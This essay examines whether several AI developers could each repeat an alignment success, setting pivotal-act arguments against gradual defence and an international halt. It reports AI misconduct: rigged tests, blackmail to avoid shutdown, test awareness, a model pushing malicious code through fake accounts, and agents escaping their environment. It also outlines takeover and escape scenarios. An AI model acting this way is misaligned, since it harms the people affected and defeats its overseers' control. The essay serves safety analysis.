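# Can many AI developers repeat an alignment success?

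## What does it mean to repeat an alignment success, and why does it matter?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it could get away with something else. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the British government institute that tests advanced models, defines it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", within the limits people have set for it. Researchers have long argued about whether anyone can do this for a system much more capable than a human. If one developer can, a narrower question is whether others can too.

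One company, the leader, might have an aligned AI system that does research, writes software and plans better than any person. Several other companies, the later developers, might be between a few months and a few years from the same capability, with nobody knowing whether their systems will be aligned too. The leader would have to decide what to do with its head start. It could try to stop the others, help them, or carry on, and how wise each choice is would depend a good deal on how likely the others are to succeed at alignment.

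In a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that the first actor able to destroy the world would have a head start of two years before five more could do so. Today's gaps between developers are shorter. In late 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are followed by SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and by companies with open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best public models on 3 December 2026, and the best American open-weight model 177 days behind. The leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

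The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months overall and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks on its own from start to finish. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from Z.ai had similarly strong abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and the case concerns misuse by people rather than an AI pursuing its own aims. Still, it shows a second developer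 reaching similar capabilities within half a year without the leader's precautions.

### The dispute over the first success

From here on, an "alignment success" means an aligned system that is capable enough to be catastrophic if it were misaligned. A weak system that harms nobody does not qualify. Yudkowsky compares such weak systems to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop the next company from building a dangerous one.

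People use different standards for calling a system "aligned". UK AISI's definition requires reliability. Yudkowsky would settle for far less. He would accept a system that completes some enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, though he thinks developers are not on course to manage even that. More developers will meet a low standard than a high one, so two people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about whether a success is repeatable if they mean different things by success.

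Repeating an alignment success matters because of what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Failure would allow no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here they could learn only from the failures of earlier, weaker systems. The leader's success does not remove the danger, because each later developer faces a critical try with its own system. A failure by the fourth company could be as bad as a failure by the first, unless the misaligned system is contained, meaning that it is stopped before it does irreversible harm. People disagree about whether the aligned systems already running could do that.

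Yudkowsky holds that the leader must use the first aligned AI to carry out a pivotal act, one large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and Yudkowsky's best-known critic on this point, expects more from gradual strengthening, in which many smaller uses of aligned AI, such as safety research, security and warning, lower the danger without any single decisive action. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a position between the two, arguing that the world may well need a pivotal outcome but that no single actor has to bring it about alone.

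If later developers will mostly fail at alignment, a leader that holds back from a pivotal act has gained only a delay, unless containment works. If they will mostly succeed, a pivotal act would be an enormous risk taken to prevent something that was unlikely anyway. Even if many developers succeed, though, people could still be in danger from one another. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many developers have AI that faithfully follows orders, and whoever attacks first probably wins.

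### Four kinds of repetition

A success is repeatable if the same developer or another can achieve it again with high probability. This definition covers several different events, and distinguishing them requires a few terms from model development.

During pretraining, a long first stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on practice tasks. The recipe is the data, methods and settings used in both stages. A training run is one execution of the recipe, and a number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the training data. The same recipe with a new seed produces a somewhat different model.

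Most of the worry about misalignment concerns post-training. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, puts the chance that pretraining alone creates a catastrophic problem at 1% to 5%, down from the 5% to 10% he gave about two years earlier. He is most concerned about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gaining resources and influence helps the model succeed. His earlier estimate for that threat was 20% to 25%. Reinforcement learning also produces a milder problem that is already common, called reward hacking, in which the model meets a task's measured goal by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, such as rigging the tests that check its code. So when one developer hopes to reuse another's recipe, the post-training part probably accounts for most of the value and most of the ways to go wrong.

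With these terms, a repeated success could be any of four things:

- The same developer runs the same recipe again, with a new seed, and gets another aligned model (a rerun).
- The same developer aligns its next, more capable model (a successor).
- Another developer succeeds with the leader's recipe (a shared recipe).
- Another developer succeeds without it (an independent success).

The dispute about pivotal acts is mostly about shared recipes and independent successes, since the fear is about what other companies will build. In practice the two are hard to separate. Staff change employers and companies publish some of their methods, so a later developer may well know part of the recipe already.

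Open weights, however, reveal only part of the recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Downloading an aligned model also doesn't repeat an alignment success, because the company only has a copy of the leader's system and must do its own alignment work once it trains that copy further or builds something stronger. Further training can also undo the leader's alignment work. Leike (2026) remarks in *Alignment is not solved* that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Anthropic's Claude that is just as smart.

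A rerun is the most direct check for luck. If the leader, with its own staff, data and machines, cannot get the same result from its own recipe twice, an outsider has little reason to expect to get it. Successors matter because capability keeps rising. By the time a later developer is using the leader's recipe, it may be training a more capable system than the recipe was designed for, and it then faces the same difficulty as the leader does with its next model. Evidence about reruns and successors is also the easiest to get, because researchers can retrain small models many times and the large companies release new models every few months.

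The inference has limits, though. A recipe that works on every rerun at one company may not work on a model with different pretraining. Developers could also succeed independently without any one recipe being stable, because if a great many methods work, it matters little that some are unreliable.

All four kinds concern what a developer *can* do. A developer that can align its system may still choose not to because of the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. A company half a year behind the leader has an obvious motive to avoid this tax. Z.ai's weak safeguards could reflect a lack of skill or a lack of interest, and better methods would help only with the lack of skill.

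### Good test results and alignment successes

Nobody can yet point to an alignment success in the sense above, but developers do have good test results, some of them very good. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes the company's best measure, automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as one where the model under test can avoid an imminent shutdown only by harming humans, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Between May and November 2025, the results improved with each Claude generation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5. The tested rate of "agentic misalignment", which in earlier models included blackmail to avoid a shutdown, fell to about zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote in January 2026.

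This appears to be repetition both in successor models and across companies. But Leike calls it alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. They rely on that to write training data, review transcripts and judge whether a score means anything. Hubinger similarly says the failures seen so far were easy to catch because the models wrote out their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. He expects more capable models to hide their intentions better. Developers would then face what he calls "one-shotting alignment", which means designing a training process they trust to work without being able to check reliably that it did.

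Yudkowsky had made a more pessimistic argument for this sort of gap in 2022. He argued that training has to happen at a level of capability where mistakes are survivable, so the alignment it produces must carry over to a level where they are not. Some problems may appear only at that higher level. One example is a system that deliberately behaves well to deceive its overseers. Lacking better knowledge, he supposes that this is about the median problem in order of appearance, in which case around half of the problems would first appear after it. That estimate depends on his assumption about the median. Leike sees an easier approach, in which developers only need to align a system about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they can still follow, and then let it take on the harder problem.

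Models that can recognise a test already make good results harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but it also found that models can tell an evaluation from real use, so a model that would sabotage only when unobserved could produce the same clean record. How much this matters is unclear. Leike reports that Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more alert to tests, and the final model was both less alert to them and better behaved. He guesses that test awareness explains only a small part of the progress, though he does not vouch for other companies' models.

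Then, in July 2026, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, failed badly on alignment while UK AISI was testing its hacking skills. The testers had switched internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. At a rate of 9 in 43, a tester who stopped after three runs would have seen nothing wrong about half the time.

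In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. A test that only asked questions would have recorded the right answer and missed the attacks. Mythos 5 was the most prominent case, but models from other companies showed similar results, so on this evidence a failure can recur across developers as readily as a good score.

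Newer models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree over whether the models improved because of better training or because they had noticed that they were in a test. The improvement would count towards an alignment success only if it came from better training.

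## Why would the first aligned AI have to act before others are built?

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act assumes that the leading developer has somehow overcome the difficulties with training and testing and has a very capable system it can trust. He argues that the developer then has a short time to stop everyone else, and that its success will have changed very little if it doesn't use that time.

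### The argument as a list of premises

The argument takes up points 3 to 7 of "AGI Ruin", his 2022 essay for MIRI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Failure on the first critical try is final.
2. The capability spreads. Two years after the leader could destroy the world, five other actors could do it too, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms.
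3. Restraint only buys time. If every large company holds back, smaller ones get there later, unless progress in hardware and software comes to a complete stop across the whole Earth.
4. A weak, safe system does not stop anybody else from building a strong one.
5. No use of AI is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop the others.

He concludes that the leader must use a powerful aligned system to do something large enough to prevent later failures, while the number of actors with such systems is still "few or one".

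The least obvious of these claims is that no act a weak AI could carry out would be enough. Yudkowsky argues that if such an act existed, people could do it today without AI. They can't, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The leader therefore needs a system that can do things its own staff could not work out, and such a system can't be safe merely because it is weak. He compares it to a nuclear core, which is safe only while its design keeps it from melting down.

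Yudkowsky's example of a weak act is using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter, which he says would be "cool" but would not stop the next company. He is probably right about Twitter, but it is less clear that the same holds for every kind of ordinary work done in enormous quantity. A system no cleverer than a good engineer can still do far more work than all the engineers in the world, if it is cheap and people can run enough copies.

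Yudkowsky also separates the burden of having a single try from the burden of having a deadline. He thinks a deadline would be a terrible challenge by historical standards even with unlimited safe retries, and so would a single try even with unlimited time to prepare. The deadline exists only because of the later developers. Without them, a leader with an aligned system could take decades to decide what to do with it.

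### What "burn all GPUs" is for

In this example, an aligned AI designs tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air, find the chips and destroy them. Yudkowsky's technical reason for not wanting anyone to try this is that finding chips all over the world involves so many complications that the AI would be needlessly difficult to align. In a written conversation in September 2021, he said he had in mind another act for which an AI would be easier to align. He did not name it, but said that it too would be politically unacceptable.

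The example therefore indicates how much power is needed. He calls it a mild overestimate because, if nothing easier would work, burning the chips would be the minimum and so the correct plan. He also tests other people's alignment proposals by asking how they would align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He writes that many proposals fail this test, either because the system could not do anything so powerful or because a system that could would not be easy to align.

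Nobody else can check an estimate of how much power an unnamed act needs. If it needs much less than the example, a leader could do it with a less dangerous system, and the problem becomes much easier. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd doubts that the first AGI could do anything like melting chips with nanotechnology if AI improves fairly slowly. It would have to break into rival projects' software and sabotage them, then watch everyone closely enough to prevent new ones. That might fail or escalate to nuclear war.

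In the 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a gentler act, which was to have the AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would take more alignment, because a system that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considers both more dangerous than engineering nanotechnology. Ngo's suggestion is close to Leike's plan of first aligning an AI that can do alignment research. If Yudkowsky is right about which tasks are dangerous, that plan starts with the hardest job. Ngo thought that a system trained to solve intellectual problems might be much less inclined to seize power than one trained to achieve things in the world, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

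### The premise about everyone else

The five premises are not quite enough to establish the conclusion, because a second company that can build a dangerous system might also align it and avoid disaster. The conclusion follows only if at least one later developer fails and one failure is enough to cause disaster. Yudkowsky argues at length that one failure would be enough, since this follows from his view of what a misaligned superintelligence could do. He mostly takes for granted that a later developer will fail. He writes that more actors will be able to build a stronger system and that "one of them will do so", without discussing what they might have learned from the leader.

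Shah (2022) summarises Yudkowsky's view in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo: once developers reach AGI, either the world ends or somebody uses the AI for a pivotal act before a "careless actor" ends it. In a separate question-and-answer session that month, Yudkowsky described how such an actor might get the technology. DeepMind builds it first and another developer follows within a year. He could imagine that developer also holding back if it were Anthropic. Within two more years, however, the technology reaches Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another. In one version, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all have a copy, and everybody dies because France gives it to three French companies, even though China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it.

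One participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AI. Yudkowsky answered that many of the companies then working on AI would be eager to build one, because they would expect it to be exciting or profitable and would not expect it to destroy the world.

In these stories, the later developers are reckless, don't believe in the danger, or add computing power to a safe system until it becomes more capable and is no longer safe. Hardly any of them seriously try to repeat the leader's alignment work and fail. So a method that any competent, careful team could repeat would not protect the world from a careless or incompetent one. But carelessness depends partly on how much money and effort safety takes. If the leader's method took little of either and came with the standard tools, a company with no interest in safety might use it anyway.

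Yudkowsky's premise is therefore easier to defend than the claim that alignment is inherently unrepeatable, because the premise requires only one bad actor among many. But it depends on a forecast about companies and governments as well as on a theory of AI, and the forecast could be wrong.

### Taking premises away

The first aligned AI faces a deadline only if other developers will gain the same capability, so the argument fails if capability doesn't spread. Events since 2022 have mostly strengthened the premise that it does. The two-year head start that Yudkowsky guessed at now looks too long, since the best open-weight models trail the best public ones by months. But later developers could take longer to gain the ability to destroy the world than to match benchmark scores, for instance if dangerous systems need far more computing power than those developers can buy.

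Suppose five later developers each build one dangerous system, and each has an independent 99% chance of aligning it. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Yudkowsky says that a developer who could get the chance of its own powerful system killing everyone below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort. In that case the pivotal act could be about as dangerous as the failures it prevents, even before counting the wars it might start, so a leader who believed these numbers would have little reason to act.

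Developers keep building new systems, however. If the same five each release four stronger models a year for five years, that makes 100 critical tries. If each try has a 99% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. At 99.9%, it is still almost 10%. Treating the tries as independent is crude, since a developer that has succeeded twenty times is probably doing something right, but the risk still grows with the number of tries. A 99% success rate that is good for a handful of tries is therefore very bad for a long race. Repeated success alone could make the pivotal act unnecessary only if later developers were extraordinarily reliable or had some reason to stop building more powerful systems.

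Containing misaligned systems lowers the risk in the same way as better alignment does. If the aligned systems already running could stop nine in ten misaligned ones before they did irreversible harm, 100 tries with a 99% chance of success each would carry the same risk as 100 tries at 99.9% without containment. Nobody has evidence for a figure like nine in ten, and Yudkowsky would put the fraction near zero. In his usual illustration, a superhuman system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the results. It uses them to build nanotechnology that kills everyone at the same moment, before any defenders notice an attack.

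A less extreme view treats containment as a contest that either side might win. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers AI systems capable of taking over, opposed by defensive systems of the same class that do what their operators intend. Attackers have often had the advantage because they need only one weak point, while a defender must secure many. If defensive AI could reverse this in the areas that matter, the world might depend less on difficult measures such as a global pause. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* is more doubtful, because one friendly AI would not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. But if 99% of developers succeeded, there would be many friendly AIs, and together they would have most of the computing power.

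A good enough defence might also start to resemble a pivotal act. To stop a misaligned system wherever it appears, the defenders would have to monitor every large data centre and be able to intervene in it. A leader that built this defence alone would hold much the same power as one that had burned the chips. But several countries could build it together, and people could keep using AI.

### Would equally powerful aligned AI be enough?

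Christiano and Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, argued over this in an online exchange. Christiano wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software, manage militaries and do many other things about as well as unaligned AI, which he called competitive alignment. People with such systems could expect to hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He thought Yudkowsky insisted on a pivotal act essentially because Yudkowsky doubted that competitive alignment was possible.

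Bensinger disagreed. He argued that even if aligned systems were exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, people would still need to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die, because equal power is not enough when attackers have the advantage. Unless somebody did something radical, survival would depend on every misaligned system failing to find a way to kill all humans.

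This reply shows that the argument depends little on most later developers failing. Even if aligned systems were numerous and fully competitive, the same conclusion would follow as long as one misaligned system existed and attack was easier than defence. On these assumptions, raising the success rate from 50% to 95% would only delay the catastrophe.

Christiano objected to Bensinger's framing of the danger. He pointed out that one could equally say terrorists "just happen" not to have found a way to kill everyone, yet people do not conclude that someone must take over the world this year. He expected the balance to shift towards attackers gradually, while defenders improved some technologies, states restricted access to other technologies, and governments eventually made stronger general agreements. He accepted that the world might need very strong coordination in the end, perhaps even a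 world government. But he thought this was more likely to come from ordinary politics than from an AI company, and complained that people at MIRI had not argued for the opposite view or acknowledged how surprising it was.

They also disagreed about how much could be done in five years. Christiano expected AI systems to do the equivalent of many millennia of human deliberation in that time. If those systems represent human interests reasonably well, they will do most of the work of preventing a catastrophe, and people today needn't plan it. That helps only if nothing irreversible happens early on. Another participant suggested that the real disagreement was over a local hard takeoff, in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more powerful than the rest of the world. This seems right, or at least seems to explain much of the disagreement. The aligned majority may not matter if one system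 can leap ahead of all the others. Otherwise, a misaligned newcomer faces opponents who have had more time, more machines and the cooperation of governments.

### Aligned systems with different owners

Herd reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone fails at alignment. He expects technical alignment to mostly work and the first AGIs to take orders, partly because that may be easier than giving an AI good values and partly because the people in charge of AI projects like power. Each new owner could then tell its AI to hide, build automated factories (underground if necessary), and improve itself until it can win. The owners face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and more players keep joining. Waiting is dangerous because the most ruthless owner is likely to move first.

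A commenter saw a contradiction here. If the first to attack wins, a pivotal act can't be so difficult, because a successful first attack is a pivotal act. Herd agreed that the same capabilities allow both, but he worried that decent people would hesitate until the act had become much bloodier or somebody worse had done it. Two days after posting, he added that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before the technology spread.

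He also thought people might survive for a while with a handful of such systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the systems found ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. The nuclear standoff, which he considers fairly similar, has held so far, but it involves only nine countries. Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd cites, set out two conditions for a pre-emptive act to become necessary: the decisive weapons must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody must be able to develop and use them cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these assumptions very reasonable, but they concern weapons and secrecy, and alignment research cannot do much about either. A repeatable alignment success might even worsen Herd's problem by giving more people an AI that does whatever they say.

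### From a pivotal act to an international halt

MIRI no longer puts its hopes in a first aligned AI. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Until recently, it had placed much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", which fairly describes a pivotal act. It changed its view because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than it expected. It still called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely than every other plan it knew of. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose one later.

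MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the aim as stopping frontier development for "a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

The new plan is compatible with the old argument, because Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. At the time he treated such a stop as out of reach. In the 2021 session he had asked what a few months or years of delay would be for if everyone died at the end. MIRI now proposes to bring about the stop and use the time it would provide. According to the strategy update, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They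 would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to those smarter people.

Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. Its central claim, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*, covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. The 2022 argument needed at least one later developer to fail, and left open what would happen if the leader succeeded. In the book's argument the leader fails too, so there is no success to repeat. It then doesn't matter whether the second company is careful or the recipe is stable, at least while the techniques stay the same.

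Like the pivotal act, the halt depends heavily on the premise that one failure is enough. In the book's online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some nations may be reckless enough to go ahead even if most understand the danger. They therefore want monitoring and strict enforcement, with the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. The aim is still to prevent everyone from building a dangerous AI, but governments would do this openly with tools they already have, and nobody would have to trust an AI powerful enough to do it for them. A halt can also attract people who reject the rest of the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI takeover, and adds that others might support one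 because they fear mass unemployment, the misuse of AI or geopolitical instability.

A Lawfare review of the book finds its main thesis unproven because it depends on questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The older argument was also weakest on these points. Someone who thinks the first company has a fair chance of success, or that defenders have a fair chance of containing a failure, has little reason to change their mind because the proposal is now a halt. If no halt comes and a developer does succeed, the 2022 argument for acting at once applies again, with all its original premises.

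Even a successful halt would leave open whether other developers could repeat an alignment success. Under MIRI's strategy update, a halt could end only once people understood the systems far better than they do now and could keep those systems away from "malicious or incautious actors". There would be less need to worry about incautious actors if a good understanding of alignment meant that everyone who built such a system would build a safe one.

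## Why might many aligned systems make a decisive act unnecessary?

Christiano thinks people can survive the dangerous years without a "pivotal act" that stops all the careless developers at once. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's essay, he calls the idea of such an act "misguided". He argues that aligned systems can instead advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned system might have used to grow explosively, and that these uses can greatly reduce the risk even if none is decisive.

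He agrees that misaligned AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that people would almost certainly lose control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. He disagrees about what the rest of the world will look like by then. If somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, he thinks the result would be sudden doom. But he expects slightly weaker systems to come first, and to have either transformed research or killed people in "more boring ways" before any AI can overpower humans with nanotechnology.

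Modest uses of aligned systems could add up. In the earlier example, 100 critical tries at 99% success each gave a 63% chance of at least one failure. Suppose that aligned systems halve the chance that a try fails, persuade developers to make half as many tries, and stop half of the misaligned systems that still appear. The chance of at least one uncontained failure is then about 12%. These figures are invented, and the result depends on partial progress being possible on all three. If nobody can stop a misaligned system once it exists, the risk is nearly twice as high.

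### Using aligned AI for alignment research

Christiano expects AI to become useful for research gradually, by generating ideas, recognising problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could check the work. Christiano answers that in almost every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it.

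Better research raises later developers' chance of success. If the leading developer's systems find a method that takes few resources and keeps working as capability grows, a company with few alignment researchers can use it too, provided it hears of the method and wants it. The method does nothing about a misaligned system that is already outside human control.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues in *Success without dignity* that alignment research would not have to keep up with capabilities for long, because one decisive method might be enough. He thinks AI systems would be especially good at interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, because large numbers of them could work through analyses of a bigger system.

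The same AI workers can also make AI more capable, as Karnofsky says. Christiano concedes that faster research does not remove the problem, because AIs may fail where humans have failed. AI may also speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A company can train a system to do capabilities research by rewarding higher benchmark scores, but progress in alignment is much harder to define. In that case, AI workers could make later developers' critical tries come sooner without making them much safer.

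### Showing people the danger

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who also opposes pivotal acts, suggests in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a company will probably develop surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to stop its rivals by force at the last minute. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes more technical demonstrations. Researchers could deliberately train a model to show a dangerous pattern while keeping it too weak to do much harm. They could also manipulate a model's internal workings to simulate a chance to take over the world, and see whether it takes the chance.

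A convincing demonstration could lead later developers to wait or spend more on alignment, which would improve their chances of success. It could also persuade governments to pay for monitoring and security, which would limit the damage when a developer fails anyway.

People might not respond, however. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a debate about whether defences can keep pace with AI attacks, Yudkowsky points out that governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, in which laboratories give viruses new abilities, even after Covid-19. In 2019 Christiano gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, and the pandemic lowered his estimate.

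In August 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". So an incident changed a developer's behaviour, at least when its own systems had caused it. But within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

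Pachocki's words suggest that some people inside the companies would welcome a slower race. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the idea that everyone building AI wants to slow down and races only because the others do. If he is right, a demonstration will have to change what some developers want, as well as reassure them that their rivals are worried too.

### Leaving less for a misaligned system to take

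"Free energy" is a metaphor for opportunities that nobody has used yet. A misaligned system that escapes probably needs money, computing power and human helpers before it can overpower anyone. It might get them by breaking into badly protected computers, selling work that nobody else can do as cheaply, or inventing something valuable. If aligned systems already guard the computers, do the work and make the inventions, it has far fewer of these opportunities. Karnofsky adds that a misaligned system would have trouble gaining allies while competing with safe systems of similar power. He also thinks it would be less likely to do any damage if it would probably lose in the end.

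Having many aligned systems in use lowers the harm of an alignment failure without raising any developer's chance of success, so it protects even against a developer with no interest in safety. But people must be using aligned systems almost everywhere, which is unlikely if the alignment tax is high.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a well-known scenario in which misaligned AI wipes out humanity. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. If the best AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best can surely put sensors and air filters in buildings to stop engineered diseases.

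That depends on whether the second-best AI is aligned. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one misaligned coalition. People would be asking those same AIs to build the defences, and the AIs could build bad ones. The free-energy argument therefore works only if at least some of the most capable systems are aligned when the trouble starts.

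### How states and rivals would react

Christiano's other main objection to pivotal acts is political. A company with enough hard power to restrict everyone's computers could also "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond. Persuading governments by ordinary means to restrict computers would be a historically unusual success, but Christiano still gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

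Nuclear weapons could make states worry early about falling behind in AI. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming first strike has always been very difficult, because the attacker must destroy all of the other side's weapons and prevent a launch on warning. But countries with weaker AI might struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough to keep their deterrent credible. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might attack while it still could.

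This danger would remain even if the leader had good intentions. A company with a huge lead that planned only gradual strengthening might look just as threatening to the Russian or Chinese government, which could not verify its plans. Christiano's objection therefore applies to large, secretive leads in general, and it gives a cautious leader a reason to let other governments see what it is doing.

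Critch argues that the harm begins long before anyone has an AI capable of a pivotal act. A company that plans to threaten its competitors until they shut down, or to sabotage their computers, must hire people who will tolerate that. He predicts that they will distrust other institutions and, as the company grows, one another. When staff leave, word of the plan spreads. The competitors then fear for their property and physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. If the company gets the AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

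A leader that wants others to repeat its success has a serious problem if it plans to destroy their data centres. A rival has little reason to install safety tools made by such a company, and may take its warnings as a trick to slow the rival down. Critch says only that other institutions will not want to work with such a company, but refusing its safety methods would be a natural result.

His argument is a prediction about how organisations behave, and there is little evidence to test it. He notes with relief that the successful AI companies do not seem to believe in pivotal acts. In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one reader objected that someone who expects everyone to die without a pivotal act will put up with many problems, so whether such intentions cause problems is not the strategic question.

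Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that if the world lets other AGI projects keep running, one of them will probably cause human extinction eventually. He also wants humanity to develop ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to do the planning.

### A careful leader in a race with careless rivals

Karnofsky gives the fullest account of what a leader could do instead. He compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers. Rushing may set off a mine, but moving too slowly may let less careful developers get ahead. He hopes that at any given time the cautious developers will together be able to "contain" the incautious ones. He uses the word broadly enough to include preventing a careless company from deploying a misaligned system.

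Much of his plan concerns who gets which information. The leader would share safety techniques widely but be more selective about demonstrating what its systems can do, because demonstrations might spur careless rivals to race harder. It would guard its model weights against everyone, including state hackers. These categories overlap, since an insight that makes a system safer may also help people build a powerful one.

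The leader would also look for deals with its rivals, from sharing safety information to merging, although competition law might obstruct them. Each project might let the others' AI systems monitor it for signs of danger, provided those systems reported only the relevant facts. Governments would look for dangerous projects much as the United States looks for secret nuclear programmes. Once the leader was confident in its own systems, it would deploy them urgently, so that safe AI was already patching software and earning money when a careless rival's system arrived.

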